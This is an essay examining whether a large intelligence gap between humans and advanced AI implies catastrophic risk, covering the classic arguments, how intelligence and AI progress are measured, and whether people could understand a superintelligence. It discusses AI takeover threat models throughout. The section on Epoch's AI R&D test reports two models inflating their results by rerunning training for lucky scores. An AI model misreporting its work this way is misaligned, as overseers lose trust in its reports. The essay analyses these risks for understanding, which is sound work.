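# Does a large intelligence gap between humans and advanced AI imply a non-negligible risk of catastrophe?

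## The argument from an intelligence gap and what it claims

The gap argument is a common argument for taking danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) seriously. Humans are more intelligent than other animals, and the fate of other animals now depends largely on what humans want. If people build machines that exceed human intelligence by a similar margin, the fate of humans may come to depend on the machines' goals. Proponents conclude that a large intelligence gap between humans and AI carries a risk of catastrophe big enough to act on.

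The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a well-known version of the argument in a public question-and-answer session on Reddit in October 2015. A teacher of AI had asked what to tell students who picture an evil machine. Hawking replied that the danger was competence, not malice. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may bear ants no ill will, but if an anthill stands where the water will rise, "too bad for the ants". Tegmark (2015), *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, reprinted the reply in full. CNN's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015) carried the remark on 8 October, and others have retold it since. In Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, the engineers "don't care or even notice". That change matters because a machine far more intelligent than people would hardly overlook them, so the comparison has to rest on the engineers not caring.

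Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses gorillas as his example in *Human Compatible* (2019). He writes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally started the line that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". His "gorilla problem" is the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines of substantially greater intelligence.

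The gorilla and ant examples support different steps of the argument, though people often treat them as the same. The gorilla example illustrates dependence, since what happens to gorillas depends on human decisions, whether kind or cruel. The anthill example illustrates what happens to the weaker party when the stronger one has other goals and does not care about it. The argument needs both steps, because a powerful party might be benevolent, and an indifferent one without much power does little harm.

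The worry is older than computers. In the novel *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler described a country that had destroyed its machines, partly for fear that people would become to machines what animals are to people. The mathematician Alan Turing had the novel in mind in a 1951 lecture in Manchester, which Russell quotes. Turing thought that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people would sooner or later have to "expect the machines to take control". In 1965 I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added a mechanism. A machine that surpassed every human intellectual activity could also design better machines, which could design better ones still, so that human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep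 it under control. Russell notes that people who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. The condition matters because it allows that a machine far more intelligent than people might be docile.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives a fuller version, which he calls the "second species" argument, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. AIs that surpass people at those tasks and do not want to obey them could leave humanity only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo breaks the argument into four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; those AIs will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals; those goals will be misaligned with human ones, meaning that they aim at outcomes people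 would not want; and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. He asserts only "a significant chance" of all this "without a concerted effort to prevent it". The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, published in Nautilus, argues that people can choose their future, as chimpanzees and blackbirds cannot, because of a difference in mental abilities. By building an AI that surpasses them in almost every domain, people would give up their place as the most intelligent entities on Earth.

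### What the words mean

Intelligence is the ability to work out how to achieve goals in many kinds of situations. This definition applies whatever the goals are, so a very intelligent agent may want anything from world peace to a larger stamp collection.

The argument depends on what "intelligence" means. Russell measures it, in people and machines alike, by how far an agent's actions are likely to achieve its aims. A machine more intelligent in this broad sense than all of humanity together would get what it wanted almost by definition, so the step from intelligence to power would need no separate argument. But to show that such a machine will exist, one must already show that it would win. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "more intelligent" more narrowly, to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and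 expressly excludes broader notions such as "achieving objectives". This narrow sense makes it easier to believe that AI will pull far ahead, but the step from intelligence to power then needs its own evidence. An argument that used the narrow sense to establish the gap and the broad sense to establish the power would be invalid, probably without anyone noticing. "Working out how to achieve goals" fits the narrow sense, because an agent can know how to do something without having the means, as when a prisoner knows exactly how to open the cell but lacks the key.

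An intelligence gap between two parties can be a difference in how fast they think, how many work together, or what each can understand at all. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every cognitive task that matters, a definition close to the one Undark reports from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

Catastrophe means harm on the scale of civilisation. Extinction is the extreme case, but the term also covers mass death and a permanent loss of human control over the future, even if nobody dies. The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini use a similar definition in *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, counting threats to human autonomy and potential as well as to human existence. A definition limited to extinction would exclude the gorilla case from the argument, since gorillas still exist.

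An indifferent AI has no final concern for people, good or ill, where a final concern is a concern for something for its own sake. Such an AI might keep people alive because they run the power stations, but it would have no reason to continue once it could run the stations itself. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reports that serious writers on the subject almost uniformly reject the film plot in which machines turn hostile, and think the danger lies in indifference.

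### The premises one by one

With these terms the argument takes the following form.

1. AI will come to exceed people in intelligence by a large margin.
2. That margin will bring decisive power, the ability to get one's way against the combined resistance of everyone else.
3. The AI's goals may give people no protection.
4. Decisive power, held by an AI whose goals give people no protection, leads to catastrophe.

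Therefore there is a non-negligible risk of catastrophe: a risk likely enough, given its stakes, that it ought to affect what people do.

The premise about the margin is a forecast with no set date. It does not require the intelligence explosion Good described, because a gap that opened slowly over decades would also satisfy it.

The premise about power is a causal claim, and speakers often spend the least time on it. In a talk on Turing's warning, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) says in one sentence that human power over the world comes from intelligence, so systems more intelligent than people will be more powerful than people. Carlsmith calls the appeal to other species behind this step "suggestive, but far from airtight". Bales and colleagues separate three ways in which AI systems might come to hold great power. First, they might be very good at the tasks that win power, such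 as persuasion or weapons design. Second, they might be numerous, because software is easy to copy, and a large population of merely capable AIs that cooperated could together hold a great deal of power. Third, people might hand power over without a contest because the systems are useful, as when a military gives AI control of its drones. That could happen with a small intelligence gap or none. Refuting the power premise would therefore defeat the gap argument but not other arguments for danger from AI.

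Because the premise about goals contains the word "may", the whole conclusion is just as tentative. Goals that "give people no protection" include indifference, hostility, and a faint goodwill that the AI would set aside whenever people stood in the way of something it wanted more. The premise relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The premise also assumes that the AI has goals. Ngo rightly makes that a separate claim, because a system that only answered questions and pursued no goals might be far more intelligent than any person without wanting anything people have.

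The last premise combines the two animal comparisons. Harm might be a side effect, as it is for the ants, or it might come from competition over resources. Hawking told another questioner that an extremely intelligent AI would probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources as a step towards whatever other goals it had, a thesis known as instrumental convergence. The premise also contains a value judgement. Carlsmith's argument, which has six premises to the gap argument's four, ends with the premise that disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith objects to humans losing power to systems they no longer control, without assuming that it is always good for humans to keep power.

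### Three readings of "implies"

Someone who says that a large intelligence gap implies a risk of catastrophe may mean that the gap guarantees catastrophe. They may instead mean that the gap is evidence, so that learning of it should make catastrophe seem more likely. Or they may mean that anyone who knows of the gap, and knows nothing that counts against the danger, should treat the risk as non-negligible. People switch between these meanings, and an objection that refutes one may not refute another.

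The guarantee reading, on which the gap makes catastrophe certain, fails as a matter of logic because a world with the gap and no catastrophe can be described without contradiction. In such a world, a superintelligence with decisive power could have as its strongest final goal that people flourish and govern themselves. Nothing in the definition of intelligence rules this out. Such a system may be very hard to build, but that difficulty would only make catastrophe more likely, not certain.

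The argument's best-known proponents don't claim that catastrophe is guaranteed either. Hawking's warning was conditional ("if those goals aren't aligned with ours, we're in trouble"), and in the same session he said he expected AI of human level and beyond to be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that the mere thought of a more intelligent machine causes a "queasy feeling" and "inchoate fears", and that if this were all there was to go on, the only plausible response would be to try to curtail AI research. He then looks for the reason why better AI might be a bad thing, and finds it in machines that pursue objectives their makers have stated wrongly. Russell makes a similar move in the 2024 talk, first concluding that people obviously cannot keep power over more powerful machines forever, then asking what problem a machine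 could solve such that people would be happy with the result however well it solved it.

The evidence reading is a much weaker claim. It requires only that P(catastrophe | gap) be greater than P(catastrophe | no gap). There is a good case for this. When a machine no more capable than its makers turns out to have bad goals, the makers can usually notice and switch it off. A large gap weakens that safeguard, so the outcome depends more on the machine's goals. But the same gap also makes a machine with good goals more useful, including against pandemics and other threats unrelated to AI. Whether the gap raises the total risk depends on how likely bad goals are and how much power the machine gains, which are the questions that the premises about goals and power address. The inequality would also hold if the risk rose only from one in a million to two in a million, and few people would change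 their plans over an increase that small.

Most proponents seem to have the default reading in mind. Ngo's phrase "without a concerted effort to prevent it" fits this reading. So does Russell's remark to Woodson, in a Carnegie Council podcast in early 2020, that nobody had offered "even a plausible story" about how a less intelligent species could control more intelligent machines for ever. On this reading, the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that people will be safe. Bales and colleagues recommend reading such arguments as attempts to establish plausibility, which is about the standard a default claim needs, rather than proof or very high probability.

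A default still has to be earned, and a short calculation shows where. If N stands for goals that give people no protection, the probability of catastrophe by this route is

P(gap) × P(power | gap) × P(N | gap, power) × P(catastrophe | gap, power, N).

Each factor takes the earlier ones as given, as Carlsmith's premises do. The product is a lower limit on the total risk from AI, because it leaves out other risks such as misuse by people. If the factor for the gap is 0.8 and each of the others is 0.5, purely for illustration, the product is 0.1, a risk that any government would plan for. Somebody who thinks that developers will nearly always get the goals right might instead set the factor for goals at 0.001. The product then drops to 0.0002, or one in five thousand, even though the gap is as large as before. So a person who knows only that the gap is coming cannot yet say whether the risk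 is negligible. They also need a view on whether power follows from intelligence, what it is reasonable to assume about goals nobody has observed, and roughly how small a risk must be to count as negligible.

### How often people make this argument

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives some idea of how the gap argument features in public debate. It examines episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show whose guests include many scientists and technologists, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately extracted each guest's reasoning about the risks and effects of AI, and a third compared their work and settled the final version. Each resulting reasoning chain consists of a conclusion and its premises, and each premise is classified as a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement.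 Two human reviewers accepted 196 of a sample of 200 chains without reservation. The corpus contained 1,943 conclusions about AI, of which 209 concerned existential risk. Of those 209, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

The models then grouped the chains by the causal story they relied on. In six chains from four speakers, the intelligence gap is enough by itself to create the risk. AI passes human level, a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent ones, people cannot control it or bargain with it, and the imbalance exposes them to catastrophe. Another fourteen chains from twelve speakers also start with the gap but add a premise about misaligned goals, in which AI pursues aims that have no place for people. One guest drew the opposite conclusion from the gap, arguing that so capable an entity would have no interests in common with people and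 therefore nothing to fight them over.

These counts show how often guests on one podcast made an argument, which has little to do with whether it is sound, and Koçak and colleagues do not try to judge that. Ten more chains describe self-improving AI that escapes human control because people cannot keep pace with it, and someone else might have classified some of them as intelligence-gap arguments. Still, people who argue for catastrophe at length seem to rarely rely on the gap alone.

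The study also paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers, 9,182 pairs in all, and found that 82 per cent contradicted each other. For those pairs, it used the models to look for root disagreements, meaning ones that would remain even if the pair settled every other difference. On average, 40.1 per cent of the roots were causal and 25.7 per cent were forecasts, about two thirds together, although those two kinds made up only about 39 per cent of the premises. Value judgements accounted for 11.1 per cent. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, are typical. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how the intelligence gap will open and what power it will bring, including whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people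 could recover from a failure.

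## What it means for an intelligence gap to be large

Estimating the probability of a large intelligence gap requires some idea of what counts as large, but intelligence has no agreed unit. An IQ score only places a person relative to other people. Testers set the average at 100 and make 15 points equal to one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Unlike height, IQ has no true zero, so a score of 140 doesn't mean someone is twice as intelligent as a person who scores 70.

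Differences between scores are nearly as hard to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that it makes no sense to ask whether going from 130 to 145 is half as big an improvement as going from 85 to 115. The results only rank the people who took the test, so they would still fit a scale that was stretched in one part and squeezed in another. Lewis finds the same fault in the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines about 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) to place about 200 models on one scale. Equal distances on the index are equal gains in ability only if scores on every benchmark rise with ability along a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the index still ranks the models, but the distances between them mean little. The gap argument requires AI to exceed people by a large margin, which a ranking can't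 show.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three forms that a far greater intelligence could take. One is a speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. This gap can be measured as a ratio of speeds. At ten thousand times human speed, a system could get through four years of doctoral work in about three and a half hours, provided the work was all thinking and didn't involve waiting for things like cell growth. But the ratio is only informative when both minds would eventually reach the same result. As Lewis points out, a company can roughly halve a model's response time by giving it more hardware, and few people would say that this makes the model smarter.

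A collective superintelligence is a group of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists now across many general fields. The number of minds is a poor guide to what the group can do. Ants outnumber people by more than a million to one but are far less capable. Even among capable workers, the benefit of adding more depends on whether the work can be divided. A thousand accountants can audit a thousand firms in the time one accountant needs to audit one, but a thousand mathematicians may be little quicker than one at finding the key idea for a proof.

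A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom illustrates this form with the difference between people and other animals. A chimpanzee whose brain ran a thousand times faster would presumably still not learn algebra. The ant comparison is about this kind of gap, the one nobody has a natural unit for. Bostrom also argues that a superintelligence of any one form could, given time, develop the technology to create the other two. If he is right, it is little reassurance that a machine is only faster than people, because it could eventually create one that is vastly smarter.

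The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a single number for any agent whatever in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Let π be the agent, and let μ be an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π),

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer program could produce. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. In words, an agent's intelligence is its success added up over all computable environments, with simple environments counting for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

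In principle, the formula can compare an ant, a person and a chess program without making the human the standard. All agents have the same actions available in a given environment, so wealth and weapons do not raise the score, and the measure stays close to "working out how to achieve goals". In practice, nobody can calculate the score, because no general procedure finds K, the length of the shortest program for an environment. K also depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any computable agent, however foolish, some choice of language puts its score close to the maximum. A contest between people and AI would take place in an environment as intricate as a modern economy, which presumably needs a very long program, so success there would add almost nothing to the score.

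### The objection that intelligence is not one scale

There may be no single number that measures an intelligence gap. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. Kelly challenges anyone to rank an octopus, a squirrel, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence. Zoologists have many measures of animal thinking but no overall one. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator already beats everybody at arithmetic. Kelly expects AIs to exceed people in many such dimensions, but no single AI to exceed them in all, because engineers can never optimise every dimension at once.

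The trade-off argument is the weaker part of this. A designer with fixed resources must give up some of one ability to get more of another. With a thousand times the resources, the designer could build a system that beats the old one at everything, even if it still falls short of specialised systems of its own size. Similarly, trade-offs don't prevent adults from being better than five-year-olds at nearly every cognitive task.

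In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) put the main objection more carefully. They treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. To score it, someone would have to sort all cognitive tasks into types, weight each type by importance, measure performance on each, and combine the results. One way of doing this might give a system a general intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be another, about as plausible, that gave a very different figure. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some fields and subhuman in others, and liable even in its best fields to mistakes that few people would make. They think people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI's architecture differs from the brain's.

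Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view is less comforting than Kelly's. If intelligence has many dimensions, a system that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, as people do with optical illusions, but is not necessarily unintelligent. They also take up the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent might be caught off guard by a superintelligent system that was never humanlike.

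Russell answered Kelly directly in 2019. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, grants that intelligence has several sides, and even that comparing the intelligence of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, with that of Google's search engine is "quite meaningless". A machine could still exceed people in every dimension that matters, and then no choice of weights would reverse the order. But Russell does not think the argument needs so much. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, including for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, and Russell calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, who survive only because people allow it. (Nothing hangs on the particular ability. The squirrel's memory for acorns would serve as well.)

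I think Russell's reply succeeds against Kelly's conclusion, though it moves the difficulty elsewhere.

The argument requires AI to have a large lead in the abilities that decide who gets their way. It does not require a single score for intelligence, since one party can be at another's mercy while doing worse on only some tests. The chimpanzee example does not identify the abilities that matter or show that AI will lead in them.

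### Chess and the ceiling

Kelly also asks why the upper limit of intelligence should lie far above people, when it might be at the human level or a short distance beyond. The philosopher Magnus Vinding looks at chess, where players do have a common scale. Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, uses Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player's expected score per game is

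E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Equal players have D = 0 and expect half a point each. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and Vinding cites estimates that the best possible machine would have about 3600, a difference of roughly 700 points. Since 10^(700/400) is about 56.2, E is 1/57.2, or 0.0175. Against perfect play, the best human player in history could expect fewer than 2 points from a hundred games, say three draws and 97 losses.

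Vinding argues that the gap between Carlsen and the estimated ceiling for chess ratings is small compared with the differences among people. A beginner has a rating of around 300, more than 2,500 points below Carlsen. Even an "expert", rated 2000 to 2199, is about as far below Carlsen as Carlsen is below the ceiling. Computers first beat a novice in the 1950s, but took more than four decades and about a million times more computing power to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Vinding concludes that the range of human ability in chess is wide and that its upper end is near the limit. This is the reverse of a popular picture in which a village idiot scores 90, Einstein 100, and future AI many hundreds more.

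Chess may be a special case, as Vinding concedes. The board has 64 squares, the rules never change, and both players see the whole board. Even a perfect player may only draw against careful defence, so the game limits how high a rating can go. An engineer or a general can introduce something the other side has never seen, and nobody knows of a comparable ceiling in engineering or war. The 3600 figure is also uncertain, because the strongest programs already have ratings of about that level on lists where programs play only each other, though those lists are only loosely tied to human ratings.

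Another problem with taking comfort from Vinding's figures is that, in chess played without a handicap, a gap that looks small on the scale is enough for the weaker side to lose almost every game. So even if people were near the ceiling in most fields, a system closer to it could still badly outmatch them.

### Where AI stands against people now

In the best-known attempt to give AI progress a natural unit, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures it in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an AI should complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.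 The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and on METR's coding and optimisation tasks they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

In 2017 Kelly found no evidence that AI was doubling in power at any regular interval. Such evidence now exists for software tasks, if time horizons are the right measure. Lewis doubts that we can treat horizons as amounts of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that one version change would be a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. If so, a horizon that doubles at regular intervals reflects steady rather than explosive progress in ability.

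Statistical checks also support the trend more than the exact figures. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

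Models do less well on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Work inside companies is even messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on the Epoch index and compared them with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A 27-hour horizon on tidy tasks at 50 per cent reliability is therefore no reason to expect a model to complete three days of someone's ordinary work.

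The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on ordinary paid work. It gives them real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. That figure is more than a year old and, at the pace of progress METR reports, probably understates what agents can do now.

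Epoch AI tested something closer to what Good had in mind, a machine that improves the design of machines (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each on specialised chips and asked them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, or 15 per cent after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Sol seems to have produced its method by copying older ones. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

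Both models inflated their reported results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. In its notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data but still did not fully match it. Owen and Bye take this to suggest that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as having them. They add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

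### Doubts that superintelligence will be built

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that current AI development is not leading to superintelligence. He says nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible. If it is possible, he thinks it is many key innovations away, and that enlarging today's language models will not supply them. AI companies reply that their models will find the missing innovations by programming better versions of themselves. Newport regards this as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s, which lets people discuss the outcome without going into the technical details. In the near future, he expects these companies to cause harm through reckless experiments that lead to "cyber mayhem".

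Epoch's result fits Newport's account well, since a model that could supply the missing innovations ought to be able to reinvent one recent training method. METR's study of research at Anthropic supports the opposite view. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from going further. Outsiders cannot examine much of the evidence for these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several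 plausible interpretations.

A doubled pace of research is still some way from a machine that redesigns itself without limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the METR report as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel the benefit of more research labour from the start, but the shortage could still slow progress later.

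Newport's case is also limited mainly to language models, and Newport points out that many of the most impressive AI systems have little to do with them. Some other method might therefore succeed where language models fail. Russell addresses whether superhuman AI is possible at all by asking what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. Newport's doubts are a good reason to lower the probability of superintelligence within a few years, but they do much less to weaken the gap argument's first premise, because that premise has no deadline.

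### The gaps that already exist

The gap in speed is already large for much mental work, since models read, write and calculate far faster than any person. The gap in quality is also large within chess, and AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. The gap in numbers is partly here, because a company can run as many copies of a model as its hardware allows, whereas a new human expert takes decades to raise and train. How much the copies achieve together depends on how well the work divides and on whether people can trust the copies' reports. In Epoch's test, researchers could not trust the reports.

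The definition of superintelligence requires a large gap across nearly every cognitive task that matters, and no such gap exists yet. People are still better at designing useful evaluations, inventing training methods and, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, doing physical tasks that need skilled hands. Some of these leads are shrinking quickly.

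## Whether people could understand a far more intelligent AI

No amount of time or teaching would enable an ant to understand what a hydroelectric dam is or why the valley has to flood. The ant comparison assumes the same kind of gap between people and superintelligent AI, so that people could not understand what the AI was doing at all. Critics of the comparison think no such gap can open above the human level, because people have already crossed the line between minds that can understand things and minds that can't.

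The two camps often mean different things by "understand". People understand something in principle if they could grasp it with unlimited time, good teachers and plenty of paper. They understand it in time if they grasp it while they can still act on it. People can also sometimes check a result without understanding it. For example, someone who could never have solved a hard sudoku can confirm in a minute that the finished grid follows the rules. An ant can do none of these things with a dam, but people facing a superintelligence might be able to do some of them.

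### Steps that nobody can take twice

Vinding argues that the difference between humans and chimpanzees is, in an important sense, a step from zero to one, because humans have symbolic language, which lets them represent and share complex concepts, and chimpanzees have none. Any educated person can learn a good deal about the history of life or the physical limits on space travel. Astronomers already predict planetary motion very accurately, so a superintelligence could only make those predictions slightly better. Biologists likewise went from no understanding of evolution to a detailed theory of it, and Vinding thinks that further refinements can hardly add as much.

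Cumulative technology is Vinding's other example. Some animals shape sticks and stones into tools, but only humans build on the inventions of their ancestors. Before they did so, they harvested energy only by digesting food. Now they harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. A machine civilisation might harvest far more, but it would be doing more of what people already do.

Vinding adds that neither step came with the human brain. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as people have now, but nobody could teach them any. The steps took thousands of years, as people exchanged ideas and stored them outside their heads. Since people did not get so far ahead of chimpanzees through better brains alone, a better brain alone would not put a machine equally far ahead of people.

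It is hard to decide which changes count as steps from zero to one. Surgeons can't copy a skill into another surgeon's head, so every generation has to train from the beginning. A company can copy a trained AI model, with everything it has learned, in the time it takes to copy a file. By Vinding's standard, that looks like a step from zero to one that machines have taken and people haven't. It may matter much less than language did, but an observer of early hominids would probably not have guessed that their slightly better communication would transform the planet. Vinding shows that nobody can repeat two particular steps, which leaves open whether there are others.

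Even if early humans had modern brains, they would not have understood a stock exchange or a power station. A large enough difference in accumulated knowledge can leave one party baffled even when both have equally capable brains. Teaching would solve this problem if someone was willing to teach and there was time to learn.

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson made a related argument in reply to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who had suggested that minds beyond the human level would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. In a passage that Vinding quotes, Hanson said that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension. He argued that whether one mind can understand the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all, and then on how much it knows about minds. People can think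 abstractly, and they can draw on neuroscience, computer science and the study of animal behaviour. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer, only a contrary intuition.

Ramez Naam, whom Vinding also quotes, applies the argument to an extreme case, a "Matrioshka Brain", which is a whole solar system rebuilt as a single information processor. Naam says that people can already calculate how much computing it could do in the lifetime of its star. If many such brains formed a network across the galaxy, the speed of light would set a minimum delay on every message. Since even their resources would be finite, game theory and evolutionary theory suggest that patterns of information inside them would compete, and that parasites and symbiotic partners would appear. People can reason this far about such brains, whereas no chimpanzee could know anything comparable about a human city.

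Hanson and Naam make a good case that people could know a lot about a superintelligence in general terms, but general knowledge of a mind is seldom enough to predict what it will do next. A programmer can know every rule a chess program uses to choose its moves and still lose to it without seeing the defeat coming. The speed of light limits how fast messages can travel between stars, but rules out very little an AI might do on Earth.

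### Deutsch's universality

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation, makes a much bolder claim, known as the universality of understanding. He holds that people can understand anything that any mind can, given time and tools. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) applies this view to the worry that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), machines that can think as generally as people do, would be to people as people are to insects.

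Deutsch argues that all thinking is a form of computation, and that some computers have a universal set of operations, a small set of basic steps from which every possible computation can be built. Any such computer can emulate the computations of any other. He concludes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", subject only to limits of speed and memory, and that technology can equalise both. In an interview with Naval Ravikant and Brett Hall, he makes the same point about aliens from Alpha Centauri. Their computers might be faster and have more memory, "but that's it", unless quantum theory is wrong.

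Deutsch uses the word "thinking" only for processes that create explanatory knowledge, which he calls understanding. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that all thinking beings create this knowledge in fundamentally the same way, by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. In his view, a being either can do this or can't, and there is no higher kind of mind than one that can, only faster minds and minds with more memory.

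The argument is weakest where it moves from emulating a computation to understanding it. Suppose a clerk with a pencil carries out the steps of a program that designs vaccines. After a very long time, the clerk would have a vaccine design but might still have no idea what any of the marks meant. Computational universality guarantees only that the clerk can carry out the steps. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one critic makes the general objection that being able to run any program leaves out important qualities of what people mean by understanding.

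Deutsch can answer that people are also universal in their ability to create and criticise explanations. That may well be true, and it would explain why people have physics and apes don't. But the theorem about computers doesn't prove this further claim. It gives much better support to the claim that AGI is possible, which Deutsch defends in an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website. He argues that a computer can in principle emulate, to any desired precision, whatever the laws of physics require an object to do. Since a brain is a physical object, a machine could do what it does. This doesn't show that people could understand everything a machine does.

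### Memory, time and closed minds

Deutsch's exceptions for speed and memory are also larger than they look. A truly universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no brain has. The LessWrong critic writes, "There's no jump to universality because there is no jump to infinity." If a theory is too big for a mind to hold, the limit on memory also limits which theories that mind can have.

Writing helps, as Deutsch says, and people have used tools to think since they first made tally marks. But a notebook stores the parts of an idea without showing how they fit together, and psychologists usually find that adults can keep only about four separate items in mind at once. Mathematicians work around this limit by naming a long construction and then treating it as a single item. Nobody knows how complex an idea this method can handle. It might not work for an idea with a hundred parts, none of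 which made sense without the rest, though no one has produced an example and it's hard to see how a person could.

Part of the disagreement is about who counts as "people". Deutsch expects technology to speed up and expand human thought as machines improve. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* instead assumes "no cyborgs and no biohacking", so that brains stay roughly as they are. Both could be right, since enhanced people might keep pace with superintelligent AI while people as they are now fell far behind. Much would then depend on whether the enhancements arrived before the AI did.

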